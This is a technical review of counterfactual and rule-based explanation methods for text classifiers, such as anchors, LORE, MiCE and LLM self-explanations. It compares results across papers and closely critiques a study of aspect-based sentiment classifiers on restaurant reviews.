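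A search that tries the most promising deletions first can also fail to find a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) compared SEDC, which searches this way, with LIME-C, which deletes words in order of their LIME weights until the label changes. SEDC was usually faster, but it found no counterfactual for some texts with nonlinear classifiers, while LIME-C worked reliably on all the datasets and models.

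Deletion can expose evidence for another label but can't add any, so a review that contains no praise may have no removal set that makes the classifier label it positive. Long removal sets also leave broken text. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 3.5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4. Part of the larger drop comes from losing real evidence. But after a dozen deletions, it's hard to know whether the label changed because of the missing words or because the remaining text is broken.

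FRED, which Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) introduced in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, returns both a removal set and complete counterfactual texts. It generates about 3,000 altered versions of a text by masking words or replacing them with words of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment. It looks for the smallest set of words whose absence lowers the classifier's average confidence by a chosen share, 15% by default. This is a weaker condition than Martens and Provost's, because confidence can fall without the label changing. FRED separately lists the least altered versions that the classifier labels differently.

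For the positive review "poor drinks, decent food, great service", with the share set to 50%, the removal set was "decent" and "great". But replacing either word with a criticism changed the classification to negative, as in "poor drinks bad food great service" and "poor drinks decent food awful service". The removal set alone doesn't show that one replacement is enough. FRED's removal sets were more stable than anchors in five of six comparisons. On film reviews with the neural classifier RoBERTa, the average Jaccard similarity between repeated runs was 0.86 for FRED and 0.64 for anchors. The exception was DistilBERT, a smaller neural classifier, on film reviews, where FRED scored 0.60 and anchors 1.00.

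### Masking and refilling with MiCE

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, train a language model to choose the words they insert into a text. Each training text starts with its label and has gaps where its most influential words were. The language model learns to fill the gaps with words that suit both the context and the label. MiCE finds the influential words using the classifier's gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output changes when a word's embedding changes slightly. It therefore needs access to the classifier's internals.

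To explain a prediction, MiCE then does the following:

1. Mask a share of the text, starting with the words that have the largest gradients.
2. Put the desired label in front and generate 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on all of them. If one receives the desired label, try masking less, and otherwise try masking more, up to 55% of the text.
4. If no version has succeeded, keep the three most promising ones and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

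Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews (IMDB), newsgroup topics and multiple-choice reading questions (RACE). They measured the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. They measured fluency as the ratio of a language model's prediction error on the edited text to its error on the original, so a value of 1 means the two texts are equally natural.

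| Task | Label changed as intended | Size of edit | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

With random instead of gradient-based masking during training, MiCE still changed the label of every film review, but the edits grew to 25.7% of the text. Without any training of the language model, it changed the label of 99.5% of the reviews, and the edits grew to 36.0% of the text. MiCE's success in changing labels therefore comes almost entirely from repeatedly testing edits on the classifier, while the gradients and the training mainly make the edits smaller.

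The testing takes a lot of computation. After the first round, the classifier must label 180 versions in each round, and processing an average film review took about 15 seconds. MiCE also doesn't guarantee a minimal edit in Martens and Provost's sense, because half of its changes might have been enough to change the label. Ross and colleagues leave ruling this out to future work.

MiCE flipped a classifier's prediction for a glowing review from positive to negative mainly by changing the review's rating from 7/10 to 4/10, leaving almost all of the praise in place. The edit revealed that the classifier used the rating as a shortcut, which an anchor might have missed among the many positive words.

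### Validity, minimality and fluency

A counterfactual text should change the label, stay close to the original and read naturally. These aims can conflict, because the smallest edit that changes the label may use a word that sounds odd in context. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST-2 consists of short sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. QNLI consists of pairs of a question and a sentence, labelled by whether the sentence contains the answer.

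HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which replacement word, out of the whole vocabulary, will affect the classifier most. CLOSS also uses gradients, but limits the replacements to words that a masked language model rates as plausible in context. Polyjuice and FIZLE don't use the classifier's internals. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo for a counterfactual, and its guided version first prompts for the important words.

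In the table, similarity is 1 for an unchanged text. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, so a lower figure means more natural wording.

| Method | SST-2: label changed | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: label changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
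| FIZLE, plain | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

McAleese and Keane conclude that methods with access to gradients reliably change the label, whereas language models write more natural text but often fail to change the label. The QNLI results fit this conclusion well. On SST-2, only the CLOSS results support it, since HotFlip did worse than both versions of FIZLE.

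Feedback from the classifier, rather than access to its gradients, may be the decisive difference. HotFlip and CLOSS try many replacements until the classifier's label changes or they reach the edit limit. FIZLE and Polyjuice write a counterfactual without feedback from the classifier. MiCE also uses a language model, but it changed the label of every film review because it tested its attempts on the classifier. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4-Turbo the classifier's prediction and let it try again.

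The failures on QNLI may also reflect how the classifier makes its predictions. A language model prompted to reverse the label will try to change the sentence so that it no longer answers the question. If BERT relies on something else, such as words that the question and the sentence share, a sensible rewrite can leave the predicted label unchanged. CLOSS will find the words that affect BERT's prediction, even if replacing them makes little sense to a reader.

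### Language models that explain their own labels

When a language model is the classifier, it can also write the counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to label a text, edit it minimally so that they would give it the opposite label, and then label the edited version. The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, released in 2024. The table shows how often the label changed with a plain prompt.

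| Model | Parameters | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 billion | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama | 8 billion | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama | 70 billion | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen | 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size came with an increase of about 12 percentage points. The larger models also made more of their edits in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that they are better at the task. A model that understands film reviews can replace "dull" with "engaging" and then label the review positive without any special knowledge of how it classifies them.

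Of the prompts tested, the one that kept the original classification in the conversation had the highest success rate in 12 of 20 settings. Another prompt had the model list the important words first and edit only those. This usually produced the smallest edits and the closest match with the human annotations, but Kalyvas and colleagues report that it made the counterfactuals less faithful, meaning that they changed the label less often. Their detailed results are more mixed. Averaged over the 20 settings, the label changed in 62.9% of cases with this prompt, 61.8% with the plain prompt and 65.4% with the earlier classification in view. The word-listing prompt consistently lowered the rate relative to the plain prompt only for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more.

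A model can also use a successful counterfactual to identify the important words in a text. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write a counterfactual, check that it changed their label, and then use it to name the most important words of the original. To test these words, they blanked them out, asked the model to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and had it classify the result. On SST-2, with two words per review, GPT-4o's label changed in 77% of cases when it had named the words directly, and in 82% or 84% when it had used a counterfactual, depending on the order of the steps. On Amazon reviews, the corresponding figures were 87%, 88% and 87%. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because each dataset had 100 reviews and a percentage point is therefore a single review.

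### Prompts and free-text answers

A language model that writes an article doesn't output a label for a counterfactual to change. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, solve this by running a classifier on the model's output and treating the model and classifier as one black box. The explanation then identifies which words in the prompt make the output, for example, toxic or politically slanted.

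The same prompt can produce different outputs, so a single changed label is weak evidence. Goethals and colleagues therefore generate 10 outputs for each version of a prompt, or 100 for toxicity, because toxic outputs are rare. They replace single words with underscores, then combinations of words, and report the sets of words whose masking brings a score below a chosen threshold. The score can be an average or the share of outputs with the unwanted property. As in Martens and Provost's definition, a reported set cannot contain a smaller set that also brings the score below the threshold.

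In one study, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. Given a headline about RFK Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, each model wrote right-leaning stories in 8 out of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count to 0, and masking "to" reduced it to 1.

Some of OLMo's explanations may be due to chance, because ten runs are too few to rule it out. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and masking a word has no effect. The masked version will still score below the threshold of 5 out of 10 about one time in six, so a 12-word headline would yield about two false explanations. OLMo's headlines had an average of 4.77 explanations, almost all of them single words, and the search stopped at five per headline.

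### A changed label and a causal effect

People often want to know how a fact about the world affects a prediction, such as whether an applicant's gender affects the assessment of a CV. Editing only the words that express that fact may not answer the question, because other parts of the text can also depend on the fact. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which these dependencies are known. Its three sets of generated texts are interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical self-reports and personal statements for job applications.

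For each set of texts, Toker and colleagues wrote down which facts influence which others. In the job applications, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then wrote a text from the resulting facts, an invented persona and a template. To create a counterfactual, they changed one fact, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. The reference effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts.

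They used these effects to test several explanation methods on five classifiers. One method used a language model to edit the original text. Another, called matching, searched for an existing text that had the changed fact and was otherwise similar, with similarity measured by a neural network trained on the same task. The main score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a label's probability. Matching scored 0.74, and the edited texts scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

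On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, language-model edits had instead done better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people had written that benchmark's reference counterfactuals by editing reviews, much as a language model does. Their own benchmark may favour matching, since the matched texts came from the same generator as the reference texts. It also measures how much probabilities change rather than whether a label changes, so an edited CV can be a valid counterfactual text and still give a poor estimate of how much the applicant's gender contributes to the prediction.

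### What a single edited text leaves out

A valid counterfactual text shows only that the black box gives this particular text another label. For "good food not bad", the counterfactual text "food bad" is correctly negative. A reader might infer that "bad" without "not" makes any review negative, but "good food bad" is positive. The tree's rule "if 'good' and 'not' are absent, then negative" specifies which other texts it covers, and it holds for all four of them. On a real classifier the rule might be wrong, but a reader can test it on other texts.

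There are usually many ways to change a text's label. In the web-page experiment with the linear classifier, SEDC found an average of 12 equally short explanations per page. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with people's edits of the same 76 film reviews. MiCE changed 17.9% of the text and people changed 14.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. A user who sees one counterfactual text may assume that the words changed in it are the only ones that matter.

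Collecting edits from many texts can partly show how widely a pattern holds. Ross and colleagues examined 902 film reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. To make a review positive, MiCE removed low ratings and inserted high ones far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, and it did the reverse to make a review negative. The classifier therefore relied on ratings across reviews in general.

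Goethals and colleagues also tested such a pattern on new texts. They took the 20 words that most consistently appeared in their explanations of right-leaning stories, and selected 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. The headlines' topics could explain that difference, but when they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4%, which suggests that the wording itself had an effect.

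## Anchors and counterfactual rules compared on the same restaurant reviews

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of explanation, each with its own texts and its own way of altering them. Lam and colleagues instead applied anchors, local decision trees and a version of LIME to the same restaurant reviews, using the same two neural classifiers and method of generating neighbours.

### The classifiers and the reviews

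Both classifiers judge the sentiment towards one target in a sentence, such as a dish or the restaurant itself. A sentence with two targets therefore counts as two cases, which may have different labels. The classifiers use attention, which gives more weight to the words that matter most. They use the target to help determine which surrounding words matter, then use those words to refine the representation of the target, and repeat both steps several times.

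The older classifier, LCR-Rot-hop, dates from 2019 and uses GloVe embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. *A hybrid approach for aspect-based sentiment analysis using deep contextual word embeddings* (Truşcǎ, Wassenberg and colleagues, 2020) extended it to LCR-Rot-hop++, which has an extra layer of attention and uses BERT embeddings, so a word's representation depends on the sentence.

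An ontology, a structured vocabulary of restaurant terms and the sentiments they express, labels each case first, and both neural classifiers handle only the cases it can't decide. This left 295 of the 650 test cases, all from SemEval 2016, a public collection of labelled reviews. LCR-Rot-hop labelled 83.4% of those 295 correctly and LCR-Rot-hop++ 84.2%. Answering "positive" every time would have been correct for 73.9%.

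Of the three labels, "neutral" hardly matters in practice. Only 72 of the 1,879 training cases were neutral, and each classifier predicted "neutral" for just one of the 295 test cases, although 19 of them were neutral.

### The neighbours

For each case, Lam and colleagues generated 5,000 neighbours by replacing words with similar ones. The table compares the labels each classifier gave to the original cases and their neighbours.

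| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCR-Rot-hop, original cases | 74.6% | 0.3% | 25.1% |
| LCR-Rot-hop, neighbours | 71.8% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| LCR-Rot-hop++, original cases | 81.4% | 0.3% | 18.3% |
| LCR-Rot-hop++, neighbours | 88.1% | 0.8% | 11.1% |

LCR-Rot-hop++ labelled 240 of the 295 original cases (81.4%) positive, compared with 88.1% of their neighbours. Even if every neighbour of a positive case stayed positive, at least 36% of the neighbours of the other 55 cases must have become positive to reach 88.1%. Replacing words with similar ones therefore often changed the classifier's label from negative or neutral to positive.

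This makes the task of an anchor very different for the two labels. On average, at least 85% of a positive review's neighbours are also positive, however the neighbours of the other cases are classified, so a typical positive review needs little help from an anchor to keep its label. An anchor for a negative review has to counteract the drift towards "positive".

### Looser anchors than in 2018

Lam and colleagues ran the anchor search with much looser settings than Ribeiro and colleagues had used, although they cite the 2018 paper for these settings. They lowered the precision threshold τ from 0.95 to 0.75, so up to a quarter of the altered texts containing an anchor may receive a different label. They also raised the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.25 and reduced the beam width B from 10 to 3, but kept the risk of error δ at 0.05.

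The lower threshold makes an anchor much easier to confirm. If a rule never fails, about 11 matching labels in a row are enough to show that its precision is above 0.75 at this risk of error, compared with 59 for 0.95. With the higher tolerance, the search may keep a word whose precision is up to 25 percentage points below that of a word it discards.

Lam and colleagues also changed the search to save computing time. Selecting the best candidates could take up to 400 rounds of sampling, so they capped the number of rounds and kept the best candidates found by then. They also required every candidate to have a minimum coverage. They acknowledge that the cap may undermine the statistical guarantee, but they don't report the value of the cap or the minimum coverage. Miron and colleagues, who worked with LCR-Rot-hop++ in 2023, had left anchors out of their comparison because the search converged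 too slowly.

The other two methods used the same sampler. SS-LORE trains a decision tree with at most five levels on the neighbours and reads both kinds of rule from it. SS-LIME fits a separate set of word weights for each of the three labels and shows only the most influential words that occur in the review, up to four in the published examples.

### Hit rate and fidelity

The last row of the table shows the score for answering "positive" every time. It is calculated from the label shares above and was not in the published results.

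| | Hit rate, LCR-Rot-hop | Hit rate, LCR-Rot-hop++ | Fidelity, LCR-Rot-hop | Fidelity, LCR-Rot-hop++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 100% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| SS-LIME | 96.6% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| Decision rules | 85.4% | 97.8% | 93.4% | 98.5% |
| Counterfactual rules | 33.7% | 49.0% | 72.6% | 76.3% |
| Always "positive" | 74.6% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 88.1% |

Anchors have a perfect hit rate by construction. An anchor takes its label from the black box's prediction for the explained review, so the two labels always match.

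The anchors' fidelity is hard to interpret. It is only 0.3 percentage points higher than the score for always answering "positive" on the neighbours for LCR-Rot-hop++, and 16 points higher on those for LCR-Rot-hop, where the labels are more mixed. Lam and colleagues define fidelity over all the neighbours, but an anchor gives only one label, and they don't specify what it predicts for texts that don't contain it. If it predicts the same label for those texts, its fidelity is the share of neighbours that keep the original label, regardless of which words are in the anchor. If only the texts containing the anchor count, its fidelity is its precision, and 88% is well above the 75% threshold. Either way, the comparison with a surrogate is unfair, because a surrogate has to choose a label for every neighbour.

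The skewed labels also inflate the surrogates' fidelity for LCR-Rot-hop++. Always answering "positive" gets 11.9% of that classifier's neighbours wrong, and the decision trees reduce this to 1.5%, removing 87% of the errors. For LCR-Rot-hop, the same baseline gets 28.2% wrong and SS-LIME reduces this to 4.4%, removing 84%. The best method for each classifier therefore removes about the same share of the baseline's errors, although LCR-Rot-hop++ appears easier to imitate when judged by raw fidelity (98.5% against 95.6%).

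The hit rate of the decision rules differs more between the classifiers. For LCR-Rot-hop, the tree gave the wrong label to 43 of the 295 reviews it was meant to explain (14.6%). For LCR-Rot-hop++, it was wrong on about 2%.

### Counterfactual rules that usually failed

The counterfactual rules did much worse on both classifiers. When Lam and colleagues edited the reviews to satisfy these rules, LCR-Rot-hop gave the label the rules predicted in only a third of cases, and LCR-Rot-hop++ in half. The rules were also less accurate on the neighbours. Guidotti and colleagues found a similar gap in 2018 with LORE on tabular data. LORE's tree matched the black box almost perfectly on the whole neighbourhood, but the F1 score was only 0.756 on the neighbours that its counterfactual rules covered.

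Lam and colleagues attribute the low hit rates mainly to edits that were too small to change the black box's label. They also note that some edits changed the label, but not to the one the rule predicted. This probably accounts for few of the misses, because the classifiers labelled only 0.8% of the neighbours neutral.

The hit rate may even overstate how often the label changed. SS-LORE looks for paths whose label differs from the tree's prediction for the review, which isn't always the black box's prediction. If the black box labels a review negative but the tree labels it positive, the counterfactual rule leads to "negative", and an edited text that the black box still labels negative counts as a hit. For LCR-Rot-hop, the tree disagreed with the black box on 14.6% of the reviews. If each review contributed one counterfactual text and all the texts from those 14.6% counted as hits, the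 label would have changed for only about 19% of all the texts.

Newer classifiers can do better when they write the edits themselves, as the largest Qwen 2.5 model did on film reviews. But that model could choose its own edits, whereas SS-LORE's edits must follow a rule of at most five conditions.

### More neighbours didn't help

Lam and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours from 100 to 10,000, using 50 of the 295 cases. As the number of neighbours increased, SS-LIME's fidelity rose and varied less between reviews. The fidelity of the decision rules fell, while the hit rates of both methods stayed about the same. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours, and it grew faster for SS-LORE than for SS-LIME.

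The falling fidelity doesn't necessarily mean the trees got worse. Fidelity is measured on the tree's own training texts, and a tree can fit 100 texts by coincidence much more easily than 10,000. The hit rate of the counterfactual rules is a better test because it uses newly edited texts, and it went up and down without a clear pattern. Collecting more neighbours of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to fix the counterfactual rules.

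### A measure of what the words contribute

To judge individual rules, Lam and colleagues used the prediction difference. It adapts an approach that Pastor, in *Deriving Local Internal Logic for Black Box Models*, applies to classifiers in general, which is to omit a relevant subset of the input's values and see how the prediction changes. For a rule containing the set of words R, the difference for a label k is

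Δ(R, k) = P( f(x) = k ) − P( f(x without R) = k ),

where f is the black box and x is the review. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the words disappear, the difference is 0.35. A positive value means that the words support the label, and a negative value means that they count against it.

The measure omits the words of a rule together, so it can detect effects that no single word has. But because it only tests omission, it has no obvious meaning for a condition that requires a word to be absent from the review. It also can't confirm a counterfactual rule on its own, because such a rule is about a different text. Confirming one requires making the changes and running the classifier on the result.

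### The creme brulee review

Lam and colleagues show the rules for one review per classifier. For LCR-Rot-hop, the review is "The appetizer was interesting, but the creme brulee was very savory and delicious." The classifier correctly predicts "positive" for the target, the creme brulee.

| Rule | Conditions as printed | Label | Conditions the review doesn't meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | "delicious", "very", "was" and "but" present | positive | none |
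| Decision rule | "delicious" present | positive | none |
| Counterfactual rule 1 | "delicious" and "savory" present, "very" absent | negative | "very" absent |
| Counterfactual rule 2 | "delicious" and "very" present | negative | none |

The anchor contains "was" and "but", which express no opinion of the dessert. "But" probably had no effect on the anchor's precision. The sampler replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and determiners. If it leaves conjunctions such as "but" unchanged, every neighbour contains the word, and requiring it excludes none of them. A reader can't tell this from the anchor and may conclude that the contrast between the two dishes matters to the classifier.

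The decision rule also raises doubts about the other extra words. If nearly all the neighbours with "delicious" are positive, as the tree's one-condition rule implies, "delicious" alone should have passed the anchor threshold of 0.75. The loose tolerance may have led the search to discard "delicious" in an early round, continue with weaker words and add it later.

The counterfactual rules can't be correct as printed. The review already satisfies the second one, which predicts "negative", so there is nothing to change. Both rules also overlap with the decision rule, since any text that satisfies either of them contains "delicious". A text follows exactly one path through a single decision tree, so rules with different labels can't overlap.

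The text of the manuscript, dated November 2024, doesn't explain this, but reversing "present" and "absent" in both counterfactual rules would. They would then read:

- if "delicious" and "savory" are absent and "very" is present, then negative;
- if "delicious" and "very" are absent, then negative.

These two rules and the decision rule fit into one tree that tests for "delicious" first, then "very", then "savory". The review fails two conditions of each rule, so the selection step would keep both because they tie. If the only mistake were that "absent" was left out of the condition on "delicious", the review would fail two conditions of the first rule but only one of the second, and SS-LORE would have reported only the second. Reversed signs are therefore a better explanation, though this is still a guess.

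The distinction matters because Lam and colleagues use these rules as evidence against SS-LORE. They conclude that SS-LORE can't extract counterfactual rules in line with LCR-Rot-hop's predictions because the "negative" labels conflict with the measured prediction differences. Reversing the signs would largely remove this conflict. If "delicious" and "very" support a positive label, their absence should move the review towards "negative". The low hit rate of 33.7% is much stronger evidence against the counterfactual rules than this example.

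The SS-LIME results for this review are also slightly inconsistent. A table lists "creme" among the four highlighted words, but the discussion of the same explanation names "appetizer" instead. "Appetizer" is more plausible, because the method cannot highlight the target.

### The review of a restaurant that isn't fancy

The review for LCR-Rot-hop++ is the earlier one about pricey food at a restaurant that "is n't a fancy place". The target is the restaurant, and the classifier correctly predicts "negative".

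| Rule | Conditions as printed | Label | Conditions the review doesn't meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | "considering", "you", "wise", "what", "place", "ok", "its", "is", "but" and "fancy" present | negative | none |
| Decision rule | "fancy" and "n't" present, "place" absent | negative | "place" absent |
| Counterfactual rule | "fancy" and "place" present, "n't" absent | positive | "n't" absent |

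Apart from the target, the review has 19 words, and the anchor contains ten of them, even though the precision threshold was only 0.75. Four of the ten, "you", "what", "its" and "but", are pronouns or conjunctions, which the sampler doesn't appear to replace, so they probably add nothing to the precision. The anchor omits "pricey" and "n't", although SS-LIME highlighted both. It may be this long partly because the sampler tends to turn negative reviews into positive ones, and the anchor had to keep the label negative in at least three quarters of the altered texts.

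The decision rule is short and contains more relevant words, but it doesn't apply to the review it is supposed to explain, because it requires "place" to be absent and the review contains "place". In Guidotti and colleagues' definition of LORE, the explained case must satisfy its decision rule. The way the program splits the text into words can't explain the mismatch, because both the anchor and SS-LIME list "place" as a word in this review. If the decision rule required "place" to be present, it would differ from the counterfactual rule only in "n't", and the two would be neighbouring branches of one tree. A misprint seems likely here too, but reversing all the signs, as in the other example, wouldn't fix this rule.

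Lam and colleagues regard this pair of rules as a clear explanation. The decision rule shows which words led to the negative label, and the counterfactual rule shows that removing "n't" should make the label positive. They don't report what LCR-Rot-hop++ predicts for this review without "n't". Counterfactual rules for this classifier have an average hit rate of 49.0%, so they are right only about half the time.

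The anchor also casts doubt on the counterfactual rule. Every text that contains the anchor includes "fancy" and "place". If the counterfactual rule were always right, each of these texts would be positive without "n't", so the anchor could have a precision of 75% only if at least three quarters of them kept "n't". But the published sampling procedure draws a replacement for every word from the 50 most similar words, so "n't" should usually disappear. Either the counterfactual rule is wrong for many of these texts or the anchor's precision is lower than intended.

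### How the examples were chosen

Lam and colleagues selected the two reviews using a program that favours reviews in which SS-LIME gives large weights to words that are important across the whole dataset. They compared this program with random selection and with an older version that takes less account of the weights within each review. Each method picked five reviews per classifier.

The choice between the methods relied on the "prior beliefs" of four participants with a background in econometrics, which were the words they thought expressed the strongest opinion of the target. The participants agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.841, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how many of SS-LIME's four highlighted words matched the participants' words on average.

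| Selection method | LCR-Rot-hop | LCR-Rot-hop++ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Older program | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| New program | 1.35 | 1.55 |

SS-LIME, the new program, had the best scores, so the first review it picked for each classifier became the example in the comparison. This favours SS-LIME, because the other methods were tested on reviews chosen for how well SS-LIME's explanations matched human expectations. Even so, fewer than half of the words in SS-LIME's explanations matched those expectations.

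Agreement with people's expectations is also a questionable standard for an explanation. Lam and colleagues want to find out whether an accurate classifier might be using the wrong reasons. If it is, a faithful explanation should contain words that people don't expect. For example, the correct label for one randomly selected review, "The only positive thing about Misoposto is the nice location", is negative, but both classifiers predicted "positive". Participants chose the words "positive" and "nice", while SS-LIME highlighted "only", "is", "thing" and "location" for LCR-Rot-hop++. This counted as zero matches, although the explanation might have been an accurate account of a mistaken prediction.

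The classifier labeled both reviews with printed rules correctly. It mislabeled the sentence about Misoposto, where an anchor could have shown which words were enough to keep the wrong label and a counterfactual rule could have suggested what would correct it.

### Which explanation suits which classifier

Lam and colleagues conclude that SS-LIME best explains LCR-Rot-hop and SS-LORE best explains LCR-Rot-hop++. The measurements support the first conclusion fairly well. SS-LIME's hit rate on LCR-Rot-hop was 11 points above that of the decision rules, and its fidelity was 2 points higher. On LCR-Rot-hop++, the decision rules led by 3.8 points in hit rate, or about 11 reviews, and by 0.9 points in fidelity. (Neither 94.0% nor 97.8% is a possible share of 295 cases, so the hit rates for LCR-Rot-hop++ probably come from a slightly different number.)

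The counterfactual rules weaken the case for SS-LORE. Lam and colleagues call it more user-friendly than SS-LIME because it gives both the reasons for a prediction and the changes that would lead to another one. Its decision rules reproduced the labels of the classifier, LCR-Rot-hop++, very well. SS-LIME doesn't suggest changes, but about half of those SS-LORE suggested didn't have the predicted effect.

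The comparison provides less evidence about anchors. The precision threshold of 0.75, the cap on sampling and the beam of three candidates may have affected which words the search returned, and the study didn't test any other settings. The two printed anchors show that this version of the method can produce long rules with irrelevant words, but not how often it does so. The study doesn't report the average length, precision or coverage of the anchors on the 295 cases.

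Lam and colleagues also conclude that LCR-Rot-hop++ is easier to interpret and deserves more trust from users such as restaurant managers. The printed examples can't be used to compare the classifiers because the review shown for each is different, one positive and one negative. The four participants were not managers, and they marked words in reviews rather than using the rules. LCR-Rot-hop++ was also more accurate, but only by 0.8 points, or two or three of the 295 cases.

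## Why rules and the model disagree, and what exact rules guarantee

In the restaurant comparison, only 33.7% of the edited reviews for one classifier and 49.0% for the other received the label that their counterfactual rule predicted. A rule and a classifier can disagree because the definition of an anchor allows exceptions, because the surrogate is wrong about the text in question, or because the rule is tested on a kind of text that its neighbourhood lacked. Exact rules, which hold without exception for a stated set of changes, remove some of these causes but not all.

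### Exceptions and conflicts between anchors

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 fails on one in 20 altered texts. Someone who tries it on 14 of them has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of finding at least one exception. At a precision of 0.75, the threshold that Lam and colleagues used, three texts are enough to make an exception more likely than not.

Anchors for different texts can also conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues show a classifier for which "not bad" is an anchor for positive and "not good" is an anchor for negative. The review "The food was not good but the service was not bad" contains both anchors. The classifier can give it only one label, so one of the anchors must mispredict that label.

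Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, mainly because every anchor has high precision. That argument works if both anchors have the same neighbourhood. Any text that contains both is an exception to one of them, so if each has 10% coverage and a precision of 0.95, at most 1% of the texts can contain both. But anchors for two different reviews come from two different neighbourhoods. A program that replaces words with others of the same part of speech can't add a second adjective to "This movie is not bad", so none of the altered versions contains both "bad" and "good". Both anchors could have perfect precision and still conflict on a new review, so raising the precision threshold, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, wouldn't always help.

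### Texts that the neighbourhood lacked

An anchor's precision on altered texts may not carry over to real ones. Ribeiro and colleagues checked this for tables by applying anchors to held-out cases. Across three datasets and three classifiers, the average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, close to or above the 95% threshold. However, their program alters a table row by keeping the anchored values and sampling the rest from real data, so the altered rows resemble the held-out ones much more than a review with half its words replaced resembles a real review.

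Comparisons between methods have the same problem if each method uses its own altered texts. *Beyond Attribution* avoids this by measuring all the methods in a comparison on the same neighbourhood, made by altering words in some comparisons and concepts in others.

Counterfactual rules can fail because the tree learned from one kind of change and the test made another. Suppose a classifier labels a text negative if it contains "awful" or "bland", and positive otherwise. To explain the positive label of "delicious dessert", a program replaces "delicious" with "awful", "bland" or "tasty", equally often. Two thirds of the neighbours without "delicious" are negative, so the tree produces the rule "if 'delicious' is absent, then negative". The rule fails when the test deletes the word, because the classifier labels the remaining text, "dessert", positive. The rule would have held two times out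 of three if the test had replaced the word as the program did.

### A surrogate that is right almost everywhere

The tree can also be wrong. Cutting the full toy tree back to its first split gives the earlier tree that only tests whether "good" is present. That tree has a fidelity of 87.5%, but its counterfactual rule fails on "food not bad".

Higher fidelity doesn't solve the problem. For example, a text might have ten different words, one of which is "good", and a classifier might return "positive" if "good" is present or if all nine other words are. Keeping or deleting each word gives 1,024 versions. The one-question tree is wrong about only the version that lacks "good" and nothing else, so its fidelity is 99.9%. Its counterfactual rule has a precision of 511 out of 512, but the single exception is the text produced by applying the rule to the original. With 20 words, a random sample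 of 5,000 versions would have less than a 0.5% chance of including the exception.

Measuring fidelity closer to the explained text, as Guidotti and colleagues also do, makes such errors more visible. In the ten-word example, the tree is still right on ten of the 11 versions that lack at most one word, or 91%, even though its only counterfactual rule fails. Running the black box on the counterfactual text checks the rule much more directly and takes a single call.

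Some surrogates give more faithful counterfactuals than others. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) introduces a rule-based method and compares it with LORE and a third method on real tabular data. LUX had an average rank of 2.91 for counterfactual fidelity, where 3 is best, and LORE had 1.69. The ranks don't measure how often the counterfactuals held.

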